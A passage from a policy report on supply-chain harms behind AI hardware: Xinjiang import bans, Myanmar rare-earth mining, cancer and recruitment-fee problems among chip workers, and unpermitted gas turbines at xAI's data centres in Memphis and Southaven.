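Companies that obey the Act can face retaliation in China. In 2021 China threatened companies that had announced they would stop buying from Xinjiang. Most companies operating in China then stopped publishing such statements, according to CSIS, and many Chinese listed companies stopped naming their customers and suppliers. *Policy Brief No. 7*, a University of Nottingham paper on cotton, reports that Chinese countermeasures appear to have cut some Western brands' sales in China by 20% to 24%.

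This makes public reporting, the last of the OECD's five steps, risky for an honest company. A buyer that has left Xinjiang has good reason to keep quiet about it, so outsiders cannot easily tell it apart from a buyer that has done nothing. The buyer that left can still show its records to customs privately, which is an advantage of an import ban over a disclosure rule.

But those records often have to come from Chinese suppliers. Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* warns that China's sanctions law and its control of trade data could let Beijing cut off the information US customs needs. Because the burden of proof is on the importer, a suspect shipment without records would stay blocked even if the goods were legitimate. Customs would also find it harder to decide which shipments to suspect. China has shown with its rare earth licences that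 it will restrict trade to gain leverage.

### Protecting workers and protecting industry

Critics can reasonably argue that the Act now serves American industry as much as Uyghur workers. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said when he announced the 43 new listings in 2026 that "the American worker must not be undercut and cheated" by companies using slave labour. Bianchi (2026), a trade lawyer, contrasts Mullin's emphasis with the law's human rights purpose. The BGI listing also fits a wider contest over biotechnology. The government alleges, among other things, that BGI supported genetic testing in Xinjiang, which is a serious accusation but mainly about surveillance. BGI denies using forced labour.

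Stopping forced labour and protecting industry can support each other. Xinjiang's producers benefit from subsidies and coerced workers, so their competitors need some protection for any supply free of forced labour to exist. Industry support also makes the law more durable. American manufacturers lobby against Section 1502, which only costs them money, but some of them gain when customs stops a Chinese competitor's goods.

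The aims conflict over the new polysilicon duties, which took effect on 4 December 2026. White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026) explains that the government justified the duties mainly as a way to secure chip supplies, but that the only finished products facing the 15% tariff are solar parts. The duties apply whether or not forced labour was used. Since the Act already bars panels with Xinjiang silicon, the tariff falls on panels that comply, which weakens the incentive to keep a production line free of that silicon for the American market.

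When an importer sends detained panels to another country, the ban fully protects the American manufacturer, but the Xinjiang supplier still makes its sale. CSIS recommends that customs warn friendly governments when rejected goods are headed to their countries, and that it seize and destroy goods where the law allows. Either step would help Uyghur workers more than adding a few thousand parcels to the count of rejected shipments.

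## Rare earths from Myanmar

A rule modelled on the one for Congo's minerals would probably do little for people living near Myanmar's rare earth mines. Nearly all the ore goes to China, and foreign buyers have little power over the refiners there. Boycotting Myanmar's ore could also shift mining to another country, as happened when China closed many of its own mines.

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Most are fairly plentiful, but they seldom occur in rich deposits and are hard to separate. According to *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), four of them account for 96% of the market's value because manufacturers use them in very strong permanent magnets. Neodymium and praseodymium are the main rare earths in these magnets, and small additions of dysprosium and terbium let the magnets keep their strength when hot. In 2024, Myanmar mined more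 than 40% of the world's supply of dysprosium and terbium, which belong to a group called heavy rare earths.

### What AI hardware uses

Hard drives use magnets to move their reading arms, and server fans have magnets in their motors. Chipmakers polish wafers with cerium oxide powder, and the machines that etch chips have yttrium coatings to resist corrosive plasma. Makers of ceramic capacitors, which are far more common on circuit boards than tantalum ones, add small amounts of lanthanum and other rare earths to the ceramic.

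Data centres account for little of the demand for rare earths. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites an IEA forecast that by 2030 new data centres will need rare earths equal to 3% of 2024 demand. Electric vehicle motors already use 9% of magnet rare earths, and the IEA expects that share to double by 2030. AI's share of Myanmar's heavy rare earths is probably below 3%, because data-centre drives and fans run cooler than car motors and need less dysprosium and terbium.

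A single AI data centre can still use a lot of magnets. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres. That is about 8.5 tonnes per data centre, as much as in 3,000 electric cars.

### How the mining works and who profits

Myanmar's heavy rare earths are loosely bound to clay in steep hillsides. Miners inject a chemical solution, usually ammonium sulphate, which loosens the metals and carries them down to collection ponds. Workers then turn the dissolved metals into a solid concentrate and truck it to China. Leaching a hillside takes 150 to 400 days, according to the Stimson Center's *Rare Earth Mining in Myanmar Expands to TNLA-Held Territory* (2026). Unless miners contain and treat the liquid, it can carry ammonium, sulphate and heavy metals into streams and groundwater.

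China used this method at home until the damage led it to tighten its environmental rules. In 2016 the province of Jiangxi, the centre of Chinese production, shut down much of its heavy rare earth mining. According to Crisis Group's *Rare earths*, extraction then moved across the border into Myanmar, where the armed group in control imposed few if any safeguards. Myanmar's rare earth exports to China grew from about $1.5 million in 2014 to $780 million in 2021, and the Stimson Center puts their peak at $1.4 billion in 2023.

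Mining has since spread across territory held by several armed groups. The Stimson Center has located more than 600 rare earth mines in Myanmar. The table combines its findings with those of Crisis Group and of ISP-Myanmar's *Political & Conflict Economy Tracker No. 3* (2025).

| Area | Who controls it | Growth in mining |
|---|---|---|
| Pangwa and Chipwi, Kachin State | Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO), since late 2024 | From 1,622 hectares in 2018 to 3,565 in 2025 |
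| Eastern Shan State | United Wa State Army and its ally, the National Democratic Alliance Army | At least 20 new sites in early 2025 |
| Mantong, northern Shan State | Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA) | At least 12 new mines since late 2025 |

Exports fell in 2025 despite the new mines. In the first nine months, Myanmar sent China just over 28,000 tonnes worth $624 million, more than 10,000 tonnes less than in the same period of 2024. The value fell by only about $100 million, so the average price rose. The main cause was that the KIO, which is fighting Myanmar's military, captured the mines in Kachin from militias allied with the military. China closed the border to rare earths and to the materials miners need, then let trade resume gradually and reopened it fully by late October.

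The KIO charges exporters 35,000 yuan ($4,800) a tonne, according to Deccan Herald's *Myanmar rebel group allows export of rare earth inventories to China*. Adamas Intelligence, a research firm, calculated that this would add 19% to the February 2025 export price of $24.71 a kilo. Frontier Myanmar, citing a local group that visited the mines in April 2025, reports that the KIO also took two of every ten tonnes crossing the border. Together these charges would take 35% to 40% of the ore's value. At $4,800 a tonne, the tax on 2,000 tonnes of exports would equal UN experts' estimate of M23's yearly income from taxing Rubaya coltan.

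Rare earths pay for the KIO's fighting, and Crisis Group reports that China has pressed the KIO less than other groups to accept a ceasefire, partly because the KIO controls the supply. The mines also give the army a reason to attack, and in 2026 it launched an offensive to retake the mining districts, according to Burma News International's *Intensified attacks on Kachin State rare-earth sites amid junta's 100-day military initiative*. In Shan State, by contrast, the Stimson Center expects the mines to discourage fighting for now, because Chinese and Wa companies have reportedly invested in them and neither the army nor the TNLA wants to antagonise those companies.

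The harm to residents is clearer. Landslides and mine collapses are common in Kachin, where miners strip the forest from steep slopes and then soak the ground. Tests along the Irrawaddy River in Kachin showed extreme acidity and high levels of contaminants. The Stimson Center also cites growing evidence that mine pollution causes skin disease, spoils farmland and drinking water, and threatens fish stocks.

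The pollution also reaches Thailand, where authorities have repeatedly found arsenic in rivers flowing from Myanmar. Researchers link much of the recent contamination to new mines in eastern Shan State. Some of those are gold mines, so rare earth mining may not be responsible for all of the arsenic.

### Which rules already apply

Neither Section 1502 nor the EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation covers rare earths. The EU's due diligence directive will cover them from July 2029, but only for the few companies big enough to fall under it. Forced labour laws could apply sooner. The Stimson Center cites recent research that found that people were trafficked between online scam compounds and rare earth mines in Wa territory. But officials would have to link the magnets in a shipment of hard drives to a particular mine to block the shipment under the US forced labour ban or the coming EU one.

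The OECD's five steps apply to every mineral, but its detailed instructions cover only 3TG. China's chamber of commerce for metals and minerals traders (CCCMC) published similar guidelines in 2015, which also apply to every mineral. Both sets of guidelines are voluntary.

The OECD's advice fits Myanmar awkwardly, because it is stricter about non-state armed groups than about government forces. A buyer would have had to leave Kachin faster once the mines began to fund the KIO than when they funded militias allied with a military that seized power in a coup. The KIO also governs the area, so its tax funds both government and war. A better rule for Myanmar would consider a mine's effects on workers and water, not only who collects the tax.

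### A narrow control point that belongs to China

In theory, rare earths have a better control point than tantalum, whose smelters are spread over several countries. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Its government has also merged mining and refining into a few state-owned groups. By early 2024, one of them, China Rare Earth Group, held every Chinese quota for mining the clays that yield heavy rare earths.

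Rare earth refining erases the ore's origin even more thoroughly than tantalum smelting does. The refinery dissolves concentrate from many mines and passes it through a long series of chemical baths that gradually separate the metals. The products are pure oxides of single elements, and dysprosium oxide from Kachin is then no different from dysprosium oxide from Jiangxi.

The border would be a good place to check the ore before that happens. Nearly all of Myanmar's heavy rare earths travel to China by road, and in October 2025 China reopened four gates on the stretch that the KIO controls, according to ISP-Myanmar. Inspectors there could record which mine each truck's ore came from. They could also compare a mine's declared output with the size of its leaching ponds, which are visible in satellite images, unlike the inside of a coltan pit. The images cannot show whether the workers are free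 to leave or whether the water is safe, so someone would still have to visit the mines.

China may already have some of the records. In 2025 it began requiring companies to log all flows of rare earth products in a state database, mainly to stop illegal mining at home. It already enforces its mining quotas with aerial photographs, video surveillance and checks on invoices, so it could probably also trace imports from Myanmar if it wanted to.

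### Would refiners let auditors in?

Several Chinese tantalum smelters have passed audits, so Chinese ownership does not rule them out. But the tantalum smelters had customers who could buy elsewhere, while rare earth refiners face much less competition and the state strongly influences how they operate. China has also restricted exports of its extraction and separation technology since December 2023, which gives refineries a ready reason to keep foreign auditors out. An audit by a Chinese body under the CCCMC guidelines seems more realistic than a foreign one, though foreign buyers would have to trust its findings.

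Even an honest audit might not help much. Myanmar and China together mine about 83% of the world's heavy magnet rare earths. If China refines all of that ore, Myanmar supplies about half of it. Much of the industry could therefore fail an audit scheme that rejected Myanmar's ore, while a scheme that accepted the ore without conditions would change nothing at the mines.

Because that share is so high, a company that buys heat-resistant magnets from China can assume that its supply chain includes Myanmar unless it has evidence otherwise. It can therefore skip years of supplier questionnaires and move to the next step in the OECD's guidance, responding to the risk.

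### Buyers who need a licence

Responding to harms is the hard part of due diligence here, because foreign buyers need China's permission to buy. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere cut production or briefly closed plants. China later granted licences and trade recovered. A company that has just waited weeks for a licence is unlikely to threaten to stop buying because of harm to a river in Shan State.

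In October 2025 China went further and announced controls on foreign-made parts that contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. A month later it suspended the controls for one year. To comply, a manufacturer in Thailand or Germany would have had to trace the rare earths in its components to their source. The threat of losing supply would have made companies do this quickly, and Western governments have never asked them to do it to protect miners.

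Cost is a smaller obstacle. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that tripling rare earth prices would make a car only 0.1% more expensive. The effect on an AI server is probably also tiny. Buyers could easily pay more for cleaner ore, but hardly anyone can sell it in quantity. Customers already pay extra for magnets made outside China, though mainly to secure their supply.

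Beijing has far more leverage over the mines than any foreign company. When it closed the border in late 2024, it cut the miners off from both their customers and their chemicals, and most mining in Pangwa stopped. It could require mines to line their ponds and treat their water before they can trade across the border. So far it has used the border to pressure the KIO and secure its own supply. Using it to enforce clean water standards would also cost China money, since the price of terbium oxide rose by 21.9% between late September 2024 and late March 2025, as imports from Myanmar dwindled.

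The KIO may be the more promising authority. In August 2026 it issued 14 rules requiring Chinese mining companies to restore the land and protect workers, according to Burma News International's *KIO Imposes 14-Point Environmental and Labor Rules on Chinese Rare-Earth Miners*. It needs local support, and villagers near Chipwi asked it to intervene against a new mine, according to the same outlet's *Residents oppose push to expand rare-earth mining near Chipwi Town*. But it also needs money for the war, and because it taxes every tonne, it has an obvious reason to overlook violations. Foreign buyers could pay for water testing and publish the results, which would help residents hold the KIO to its own rules.

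### Plans for tracing minerals

The G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, has promised to build markets for minerals that meet certain standards. Under its June 2025 action plan, these standards should cover matters including local consultation, measures against corruption, and limits on pollution. The G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025), released that October, made a softer commitment to increase traceability "where feasible".

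At its 2026 summit in Evian, France, the G7 (2026) agreed to start with pilots for lithium and nickel and to try to add five minerals a year, with particular attention to rare earths. It also wants to avoid "excessive cost burdens". Tracing heavy rare earths through Chinese refineries will be much harder than tracing lithium or nickel, so success with lithium would not show that it can be done.

The G7 describes the system as "based on the origin criterion", which suits governments that want to know how much they depend on China. By that measure, a magnet from a friendly country would count as a success even if the mine that supplied its rare earths had poisoned a river. The IEA notes that companies can attach data on environmental and social conditions to traced material. Whether the system helps anyone in Myanmar will depend on whether companies have to do this. An earlier IEA page, *The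 Role of Traceability in Critical Mineral Supply Chains*, says tracing helps to meet such goals when it is part of wider due diligence.

In a joint IEA and OECD survey of 82 companies, about 69% reported having some kind of traceability system, according to Altiorem's *Critical minerals traceability for energy and economic security*. The figure probably overstates how common these systems are, because companies that have one have more reason to answer. The category is also broad enough to include the tags used at Rubaya.

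### Where the mining would go

Excluding ore from Kachin alone would probably speed up mining in Shan State. Crisis Group found that the mined area in Shan tripled between 2024 and 2025, when the war and the border closure disrupted supplies from Kachin. Other causes may have contributed, but Chinese buyers clearly had reason to look for ore in calmer areas.

The harm can also move from one mineral to another, because an armed group that loses income from one often has another to sell. The TNLA banned rare earth mining in May 2024, saying it needed time for environmental plans. In October 2025 it agreed to give up Mogok, a town whose ruby trade was worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Rare earth mines began to appear in TNLA territory at about the same time.

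If Western countries refused magnets made with ore from anywhere in Myanmar, China could comply without closing any mines. It uses nearly 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, so its factories could put Myanmar's ore into products for the home market and export magnets made from other ore, much as its solar companies keep separate supply lines for American customers. India might also become a buyer, which would weaken any standard China set at the border. S&P Global quotes an analyst who sees Myanmar as a long-term investment in a more diverse supply.

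New mines elsewhere could reduce the harm, but most of the well-known ones do little to replace Myanmar's dysprosium and terbium. The large mines at Mountain Pass in California and Mount Weld in Australia, for example, produce mainly light rare earths instead. Some hard-rock ores also contain thorium and uranium, and processing these ores leaves radioactive waste that needs guarding long after the mine closes.

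Clay deposits like Myanmar's exist in Brazil, Laos, Malaysia and Madagascar. The IEA praises Brazil's Serra Verde mine for extracting rare earths from clay with a salt solution instead of acid. But the ammonium sulphate used in Myanmar is also a salt, so the most important safeguard is probably keeping the liquid out of rivers. Regulators in Brazil can at least inspect a mine and fine its owner. In Laos, where oversight is more likely to be weak, a mining boom could repeat what happened in Kachin.

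Much of the new ore may still have to be processed in China. The IEA expects mines outside China to produce over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refineries outside China will be able to handle less than 40,000 tonnes and magnet makers about 18,000. According to Mining Technology, the G7 aims to reduce its dependence on any single supplier of rare earths and magnets to below 60% by 2030. Meeting that target would give buyers more choice and so more leverage, but too few factories are planned for that to happen soon.

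Using less dysprosium and terbium is the surest way to reduce mining without shifting it elsewhere. Japan's total demand for rare earths is 30% below its 2010 level, after its government and manufacturers responded to an earlier Chinese export restriction. A cloud company could ask for drives and fans whose magnets contain no heavy rare earths. Laboratories can easily check that a finished magnet contains no dysprosium, but they can't tell which mine any dysprosium in it came from.

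## Chip factories: toxic exposure and migrant labour

Due diligence has done more to address migrant workers' recruitment debt at electronics factories than to address toxic exposure at chip factories. Some buyers have made suppliers reimburse migrant workers for the fees they paid to get their jobs. Korean chip workers with cancer won compensation through official claims, lawsuits and a long public campaign, with little visible help from their employers' customers.

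Buyers know where the factories are, so neither problem requires much tracing. The hard parts are finding out what workers are exposed to and persuading a powerful supplier to change.

### The leukaemia cases at Samsung

To make a chip, a factory coats a silicon wafer with light-sensitive chemicals, prints a pattern on it, etches the pattern with acids or reactive gases and polishes the surface flat. It repeats these steps many times. Some machines also produce radiation. Workers in the "clean room" wear full suits, but mainly to protect the wafers from dust.

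Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked at a Samsung chip plant, died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. Her father, Hwang Sang-ki, helped found SHARPS, a group that collects cases of illness among chip workers and helps them claim compensation.

South Korea has a state insurance fund for people whose work makes them ill. Claimants had to show that their illness was linked to their job, usually without knowing which chemicals they had breathed. *Occupational Characteristics of Semiconductor Workers with Cancer* (2019) covers 18 chip workers who won compensation, eight of them through the courts.

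Samsung walked out of mediation with SHARPS in 2015 and started its own limited compensation scheme, according to GoodElectronics' *Samsung to compensate infirm workers from 1984 onward arbitration decision demands*. The scheme did not cover lung diseases. A year later, the state fund ruled that a Samsung worker's lung cancer was caused by the job.

Samsung signed a broader settlement in November 2018 and apologised for failing to manage health risks properly. DW reports that it covered 16 types of cancer, some other diseases, miscarriages and illnesses in workers' children, with payments of up to 150 million won ($130,000) a case. The mediators had lowered the maximum payment so that more people could qualify.

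SHARPS found that about 62% of the people who came forward after Samsung's compensation scheme opened were ineligible, according to GoodElectronics' *Occupational disease victims ineligible for Samsung compensation scheme*. Usually the scheme did not cover their disease or workplace, or their diagnosis fell outside its dates.

SK Hynix, now the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, handled the matter differently. In 2015 it let outside investigators examine its oldest factories, chemical use and employees' health data. It then accepted their advice to help all employees who had fallen ill, including those with miscarriages or infertility. This is close to what a company that may have caused harm should do under the UN Guiding Principles, though SK Hynix acted while the Samsung dispute was in the news.

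### What the study of 200,000 workers found

The Korean government's first large study of chip workers, which ran to 2008, found seven leukaemia deaths among women. This was 1.37 times the expected number, but with so few deaths the difference could easily have been due to chance. Government researchers then followed the workers for longer. *Epidemiological Survey of the Health of Semiconductor Manufacturing Workers* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2019) covers 201,057 current and former employees of six companies. About half had worked for Samsung and a third for SK Hynix.

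The researchers matched personnel records to national records of cancer cases up to 2015 and deaths up to 2016. They then calculated how many cases to expect among people of the same age and sex, and divided the actual number by the expected one. A ratio of 2 means twice as many cases as expected. The table shows the results for women, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

| Women in chipmaking | Number | Compared with the general population | Compared with all insured workers |
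|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia cases | 32 | 1.19 (0.82–1.68) | 1.55 (1.06–2.18) |
| Leukaemia deaths | 23 | 1.71 (1.08–2.56) | 2.30 (1.45–3.45) |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma cases | 37 | 1.71 (1.20–2.36) | 1.92 (1.35–2.64) |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma deaths | 11 | 2.52 (1.26–4.51) | 3.68 (1.84–6.59) |

The last column is the fairer comparison. People with jobs are healthier on average than the whole population, which includes people too ill to work, so comparing workers with everyone can hide a risk. This "healthy worker effect" can be very large. *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers* (Lee, Cho and Shin, 2023) found that men at one chip company died at a quarter of the national rate.

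The ratios are high, but they represent only 20 to 30 extra cases among the women in the study over 18 years. The 32 leukaemia cases are 5 to 11 more than expected, depending on the comparison, and the 37 lymphoma cases are 15 to 18 more. The true number in the industry is probably higher, because the study left out all subcontract workers and anyone who had quit before the mid-1990s, when conditions were probably worse.

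Better screening may explain some of the study's other results. Men had 2.5 times the expected number of thyroid cancers, which check-ups often find in people with no symptoms. *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers* urges caution about the blood cancers too, because of this detection bias and the small numbers. The small numbers are a weakness, but screening can't easily explain the extra deaths.

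Kim and colleagues could not identify a cause, but they concluded that something in the clean rooms had probably contributed, because the risk was highest among young women who operated the machines and at older factories. The carcinogens that workers used or that probably formed as by-products included benzene, arsenic and formaldehyde. In 124,102 workplace measurements from 2013 to 2017, the levels of such substances were undetectable or below about 10% of the legal limit.

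Those measurements are weak evidence of safety. Factories took them once or twice a year, so the readings could have missed a leak or a short burst during maintenance. They did not cover radiation or the by-products of heated chemicals. They also came too late to show what women breathed in the 1990s, when workers handled more of the wafers by hand.

### Newer studies and newer cases

Lee and colleagues studied 65,782 workers at one unnamed Korean company. Eight female machine operators had died of leukaemia, against an expected 2.7. The researchers found no clear excess in any other job. The result supports the government's finding but is probably not independent of it, since the company is very likely one of the six companies.

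They also report that leukaemia deaths were 14.5 times the expected number among operators hired before 2005 and not clearly raised among those hired later. The 14.5 figure looks too high. Its range implies that about 0.5 deaths were expected and seven occurred. That 0.5 is less than a fifth of the deaths expected among all operators, but women hired before 2005 should account for far more than a fifth, because there were many of them and the researchers followed them for longest.

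*Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk*, a 2022 review of research from several countries, found no significant link between chipmaking and cancer. It warns that we cannot conclude the work is safe, because of the healthy worker effect and poor comparison groups. Grouping all employees together can also hide a risk to machine operators, since many other employees work in offices.

The more important question for AI chips is whether the danger has passed. Factories are now far more automated, and only five of the 170 leukaemia and lymphoma cases in the government study were among people hired after 2010. That low count is encouraging but proves little, because the researchers had followed those people for five years at most and cancer often takes longer to appear.

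Kim and colleagues named subcontracted maintenance workers as a high-risk group missing from their data. One such worker, Kim Tae-jin, joined a Samsung subcontractor in 2011, maintained wafer-polishing machines for 15 years and died of blood cancer in August 2026 at 46. *Samsung chip worker's family files for compensation* (Choi, 2026) reports SHARPS' account that he replaced pads soaked in chemical waste, usually in an ordinary mask, and that the waste sometimes splashed his face or soaked through his suit.

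SHARPS has collected 12 cases of blood cancer at the same site, Hwaseong. Nine of the patients worked on the same production lines as Kim, and seven of those nine died. Nobody can tell whether this is more cases than normal without knowing how many people worked on the lines and for how long. The government could find out by extending its study to subcontractors.

Other claims involve the memory makers' own staff. In October 2026 an SK Hynix worker and the families of two others applied for compensation for blood cancer, breast cancer and a brain tumour, according to Choi's *SK hynix chip workers file group compensation claim* (2026). One of the workers had analysed chemicals, one had soldered chips and one had worked with equipment that produced radiation. The claims do not establish that this work caused the diseases, and the government study found less evidence for two of the three.

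### PFAS in chipmaking

PFAS are a large family of fluorinated chemicals that hardly break down in nature. Chipmakers use them in light-sensitive coatings, in coolants, and in seals and pipes that must withstand acid. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one of them, PFOA, as a human carcinogen in 2023. Chipmakers have been replacing PFOA, often with other PFAS whose effects scientists know less about.

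People who drink water from downstream of a factory are most clearly at risk, because ordinary treatment does not destroy PFAS. Researchers at Cornell University tested wastewater from three US chip factories and reported in 2021 that standard laboratory methods had missed most of the PFAS in it. A factory can therefore pass a water test while releasing PFAS that the test does not detect. There is much less research on how much PFAS chip workers absorb.

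A buyer can check for PFAS more easily than for past exposure in a clean room. It could pay an independent laboratory to sample the factory's discharge with broader tests and publish the results, without asking the chipmaker for its recipes. Eliminating PFAS is much harder because some chipmaking steps have no proven substitute. Regulators can more realistically require factories to capture and destroy the waste.

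### Workers who pay for their jobs

Electronics plants in Taiwan and Malaysia employ many migrants from poorer Asian countries. Malaysia packages and tests a large share of the world's chips, while Taiwanese companies assemble most AI servers. Recruiters often charge these workers a fee, and many workers borrow to pay it. A worker who owes several thousand dollars at home can't easily refuse overtime or leave a bad employer. If the employer also keeps the worker's passport, this can amount to forced labour, though without the state coercion found in Xinjiang.

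The best-known evidence is from a 2014 study by the labour-rights group Verité, which interviewed 501 electronics workers in Malaysia. Among the foreign workers, 92% had paid recruitment fees and 94% did not hold their own passports. Verité judged 32% of them to be in forced labour. The study is old, covered the whole electronics industry and did not use a strictly random sample, so it can't show how common forced labour is today at plants that package AI chips.

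Taiwanese law has long allowed brokers to charge migrants a monthly service fee of up to NT$1,800 in the first year, NT$1,700 in the second and NT$1,500 in the third. These fees can total NT$60,000 (about $1,900) over a three-year contract, on top of whatever the worker paid at home. Because they are legal, a labour inspector would not report them as a violation.

Buyers have achieved their clearest results on recruitment fees. Apple requires its suppliers to repay these fees, and by 2020 they had returned over $30 million to more than 36,000 workers, or roughly $850 each, according to Apple's own reports. The figures cover phones and computers, not AI servers, but repayment is a concrete benefit, and workers can confirm whether they received it.

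### The industry's code and audits

The electronics industry has its own regime, run by the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), the association behind the smelter audits. Its members agree to follow a code of conduct and to require their direct suppliers to do the same. Under the code, employers must not keep workers' identity documents, and workers must not pay for their jobs. If workers have paid, the employer must repay them. The code also limits the working week to 60 hours, except in emergencies, and requires employers to control exposure to chemicals.

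RBA auditors inspect the site and its records and interview workers. The factory then has to correct any problems they find. Its customers can see the results, but the public generally cannot. Many buyers share one audit, which saves money, but if the auditors miss a problem, all of those buyers miss it too.

How much the code adds depends on local law. It is stricter than Taiwanese law on recruitment fees. But its weekly limit of 60 hours is looser than Korea's legal maximum of 52, so Samsung could break the law on hours and still meet the code's limit, though the code separately requires companies to obey the law. A Samsung union opposes a government plan to exempt research staff from the 52-hour limit, according to Choi's *Samsung union demands withdrawal of 52-hour exemption* (2026). An RBA audit would be a poor replacement for that limit. Longer hours would also mean longer toxic exposure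 for any research staff who help with test production.

An independent benchmark suggests that membership of such schemes has not improved companies' practices much. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre scored the largest makers of technology components on how they deal with forced labour, and they averaged 20 out of 100, according to S-RM's *ESG Watch Special Edition* (2025). They averaged 5 on purchasing practices, such as whether they leave suppliers enough time and money to treat workers decently. Nearly all scored zero on ensuring that workers can organise.

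Such benchmarks rely heavily on what companies publish, so a low score can mean that a company does little or that it discloses little. They also measure policies more than results. A zero on organising is still a bad sign, because publishing a commitment takes almost no effort.

Unions would help with both harms. A union member is there when a worker gets splashed with slurry or a broker comes to collect money, while an auditor visits for only a few days. The RBA code supports the right to organise, but where the law restricts unions, employers need only allow another lawful form of representation. Migrants on fixed contracts have an extra reason to keep quiet, because their employer may not renew their contracts.

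### Why an audit cannot find a cancer risk

A recruitment fee can be traced because the worker knows who took the money and how much. A cancer from chemical exposure may appear ten years later, in someone who has left the company and never knew which chemicals were in the room. Among the women in the government study, there were 69 cases of leukaemia and lymphoma at nine sites over 18 years. That is about one case per site every two years, too few for anyone at a single factory to see a pattern. Kim and colleagues concluded that individual workplaces cannot detect the risk.

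Finding it required personnel files from six companies and national records of cancers and deaths. A government can demand and combine these records, which a buyer has no right to. Even the government could not get everything it needed. The researchers examined safety sheets for 2,014 chemical products, and 805 of the products (40%) had ingredients withheld as trade secrets.

Chipmakers have some reason to keep their chemicals secret, since a list of them can help a competitor work out a process. But that doesn't justify withholding the list from a government health agency or a doctor bound to confidentiality. SK Hynix let in outside investigators, which suggests that a chipmaker can share this information and stay in business.

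### What buyers could ask of TSMC

TSMC is a crucial supplier under the UN Guiding Principles, so its customers may keep buying from it but have to keep trying to reduce the harm. TSMC would be unlikely to believe a customer that threatened to leave, and a customer that did leave would lose its place in the queue for chips.

Buyers still have some influence. TSMC earns much of its revenue from a few large customers, including Nvidia and Apple, and has little reason to refuse a joint request that costs it almost nothing. Samsung has a far smaller share of contract chipmaking and wants more, so a customer with a large order could set conditions that TSMC would resist.

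Buyers' most useful request would be for chipmakers to give health authorities a complete list of their chemicals, keep each worker's exposure history for decades and include subcontractors in both. Kim and colleagues recommended long-term exposure records in 2019. None of this would slow production or reveal a recipe to a customer. From July 2029, the EU's due diligence directive will give the largest cloud companies a legal reason to make this request, and a regulator could check whether they did.

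Such records would let researchers find a danger sooner, but someone would still have to remove it. In the 1990s, US chipmakers phased out solvents called glycol ethers after studies of their own workers linked the solvents to miscarriages. This is among the clearest cases of chipmakers removing a hazard, and it started with health research rather than an audit.

### How far Korean law has helped

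Workplace law and compensation have the better record on chemical harm, but not a good one. Hwang Sang-ki waited more than a decade after his daughter's death for the South Korean government to acknowledge a link between chip work and blood cancer. In GoodElectronics' *Government admits relatedness of fatalities and illnesses in South Korean semiconductor industry*, he asks for a law requiring the government to share the burden of proof with claimants.

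Korea has since met part of that demand. For workers who meet certain conditions, the state fund can presume without an investigation that chip work caused leukaemia, breast cancer or any of six other diseases. But the rule applies only to people hired before 2011, according to an occupational physician interviewed in Hankyoreh 21's *While everyone works to save the chip industry* (2026). Kim Tae-jin, hired in 2011, appears to have started too late to qualify. The physician adds that the fund sometimes rejects claims outside the rule without investigating them, and that a 2023 law on harm to workers' children does not cover the father's exposure.

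Compensation can also come too late for workers with good claims. Choi's *Samsung subcontract worker dies while awaiting compensation ruling* (2026) reports the death in July 2026 of a subcontract worker with lung cancer who had worked at Samsung's chip plants. While waiting for a decision, the worker was paying 8 million won a month for medicine. Extending the presumption to later hires and subcontract workers would help such people more than another audit of Samsung. Korea could pay for this with a levy on chipmakers, which would also give them a financial reason to prevent further cases.

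Buyers should put their own effort into finding workers who paid for their jobs and getting them repaid, because buyers have already had results there. A cloud company could start with the factories that assemble its servers. It has far more leverage there than at TSMC, because several contract manufacturers compete for the work. It could write repayment into the next contract.

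## Data centres: pollution, water, power and building work

Due diligence laws would add little to a well-enforced pollution permit for a data centre. They would mainly be useful for covering companies that the permit leaves out. A permit binds whoever runs the site, while the AI developer that rents it, the banks that finance it and the firms that supply its power usually have no duties to people living nearby.

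A data centre's location is known, so nobody has to trace its harms back through traders and smelters. Most data centres are in countries where residents can complain to a regulator or go to court. The main difficulty is getting officials to enforce the law against a company that brings a large investment and builds faster than they can issue permits.

### Gas turbines on both sides of a state line

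xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. More than 30 gas turbines powered it for nearly a year without air permits or pollution controls, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*. County officials maintained that the turbines did not need a permit, Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports, but in July 2025 they issued one for 15 turbines.

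That month an xAI subsidiary bought land in Southaven, Mississippi, a mile from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, across the border in Tennessee. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation suing xAI, describes what followed in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to run temporary turbines in Southaven. Four days later the regulator replied, in two paragraphs, that the turbines were exempt from permits because they would sit on trailers and each would stay for less than a year.

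| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 18 | NAACP |
| December 2025 | 27 | NAACP |
| April 2026 | 33 | NAACP |
| June 2026 | 57 | DeSoto County News |
| July 2026 | 69 | Gaffney |

Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that by July 2026 the turbines could generate about 1,775 megawatts, comparable to Mississippi's largest power plants. The regulator counted 69 turbines, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. So even though the site's address was known, neighbours could not easily find out what was running there. The NAACP's lawyers relied on aerial photographs and public records.

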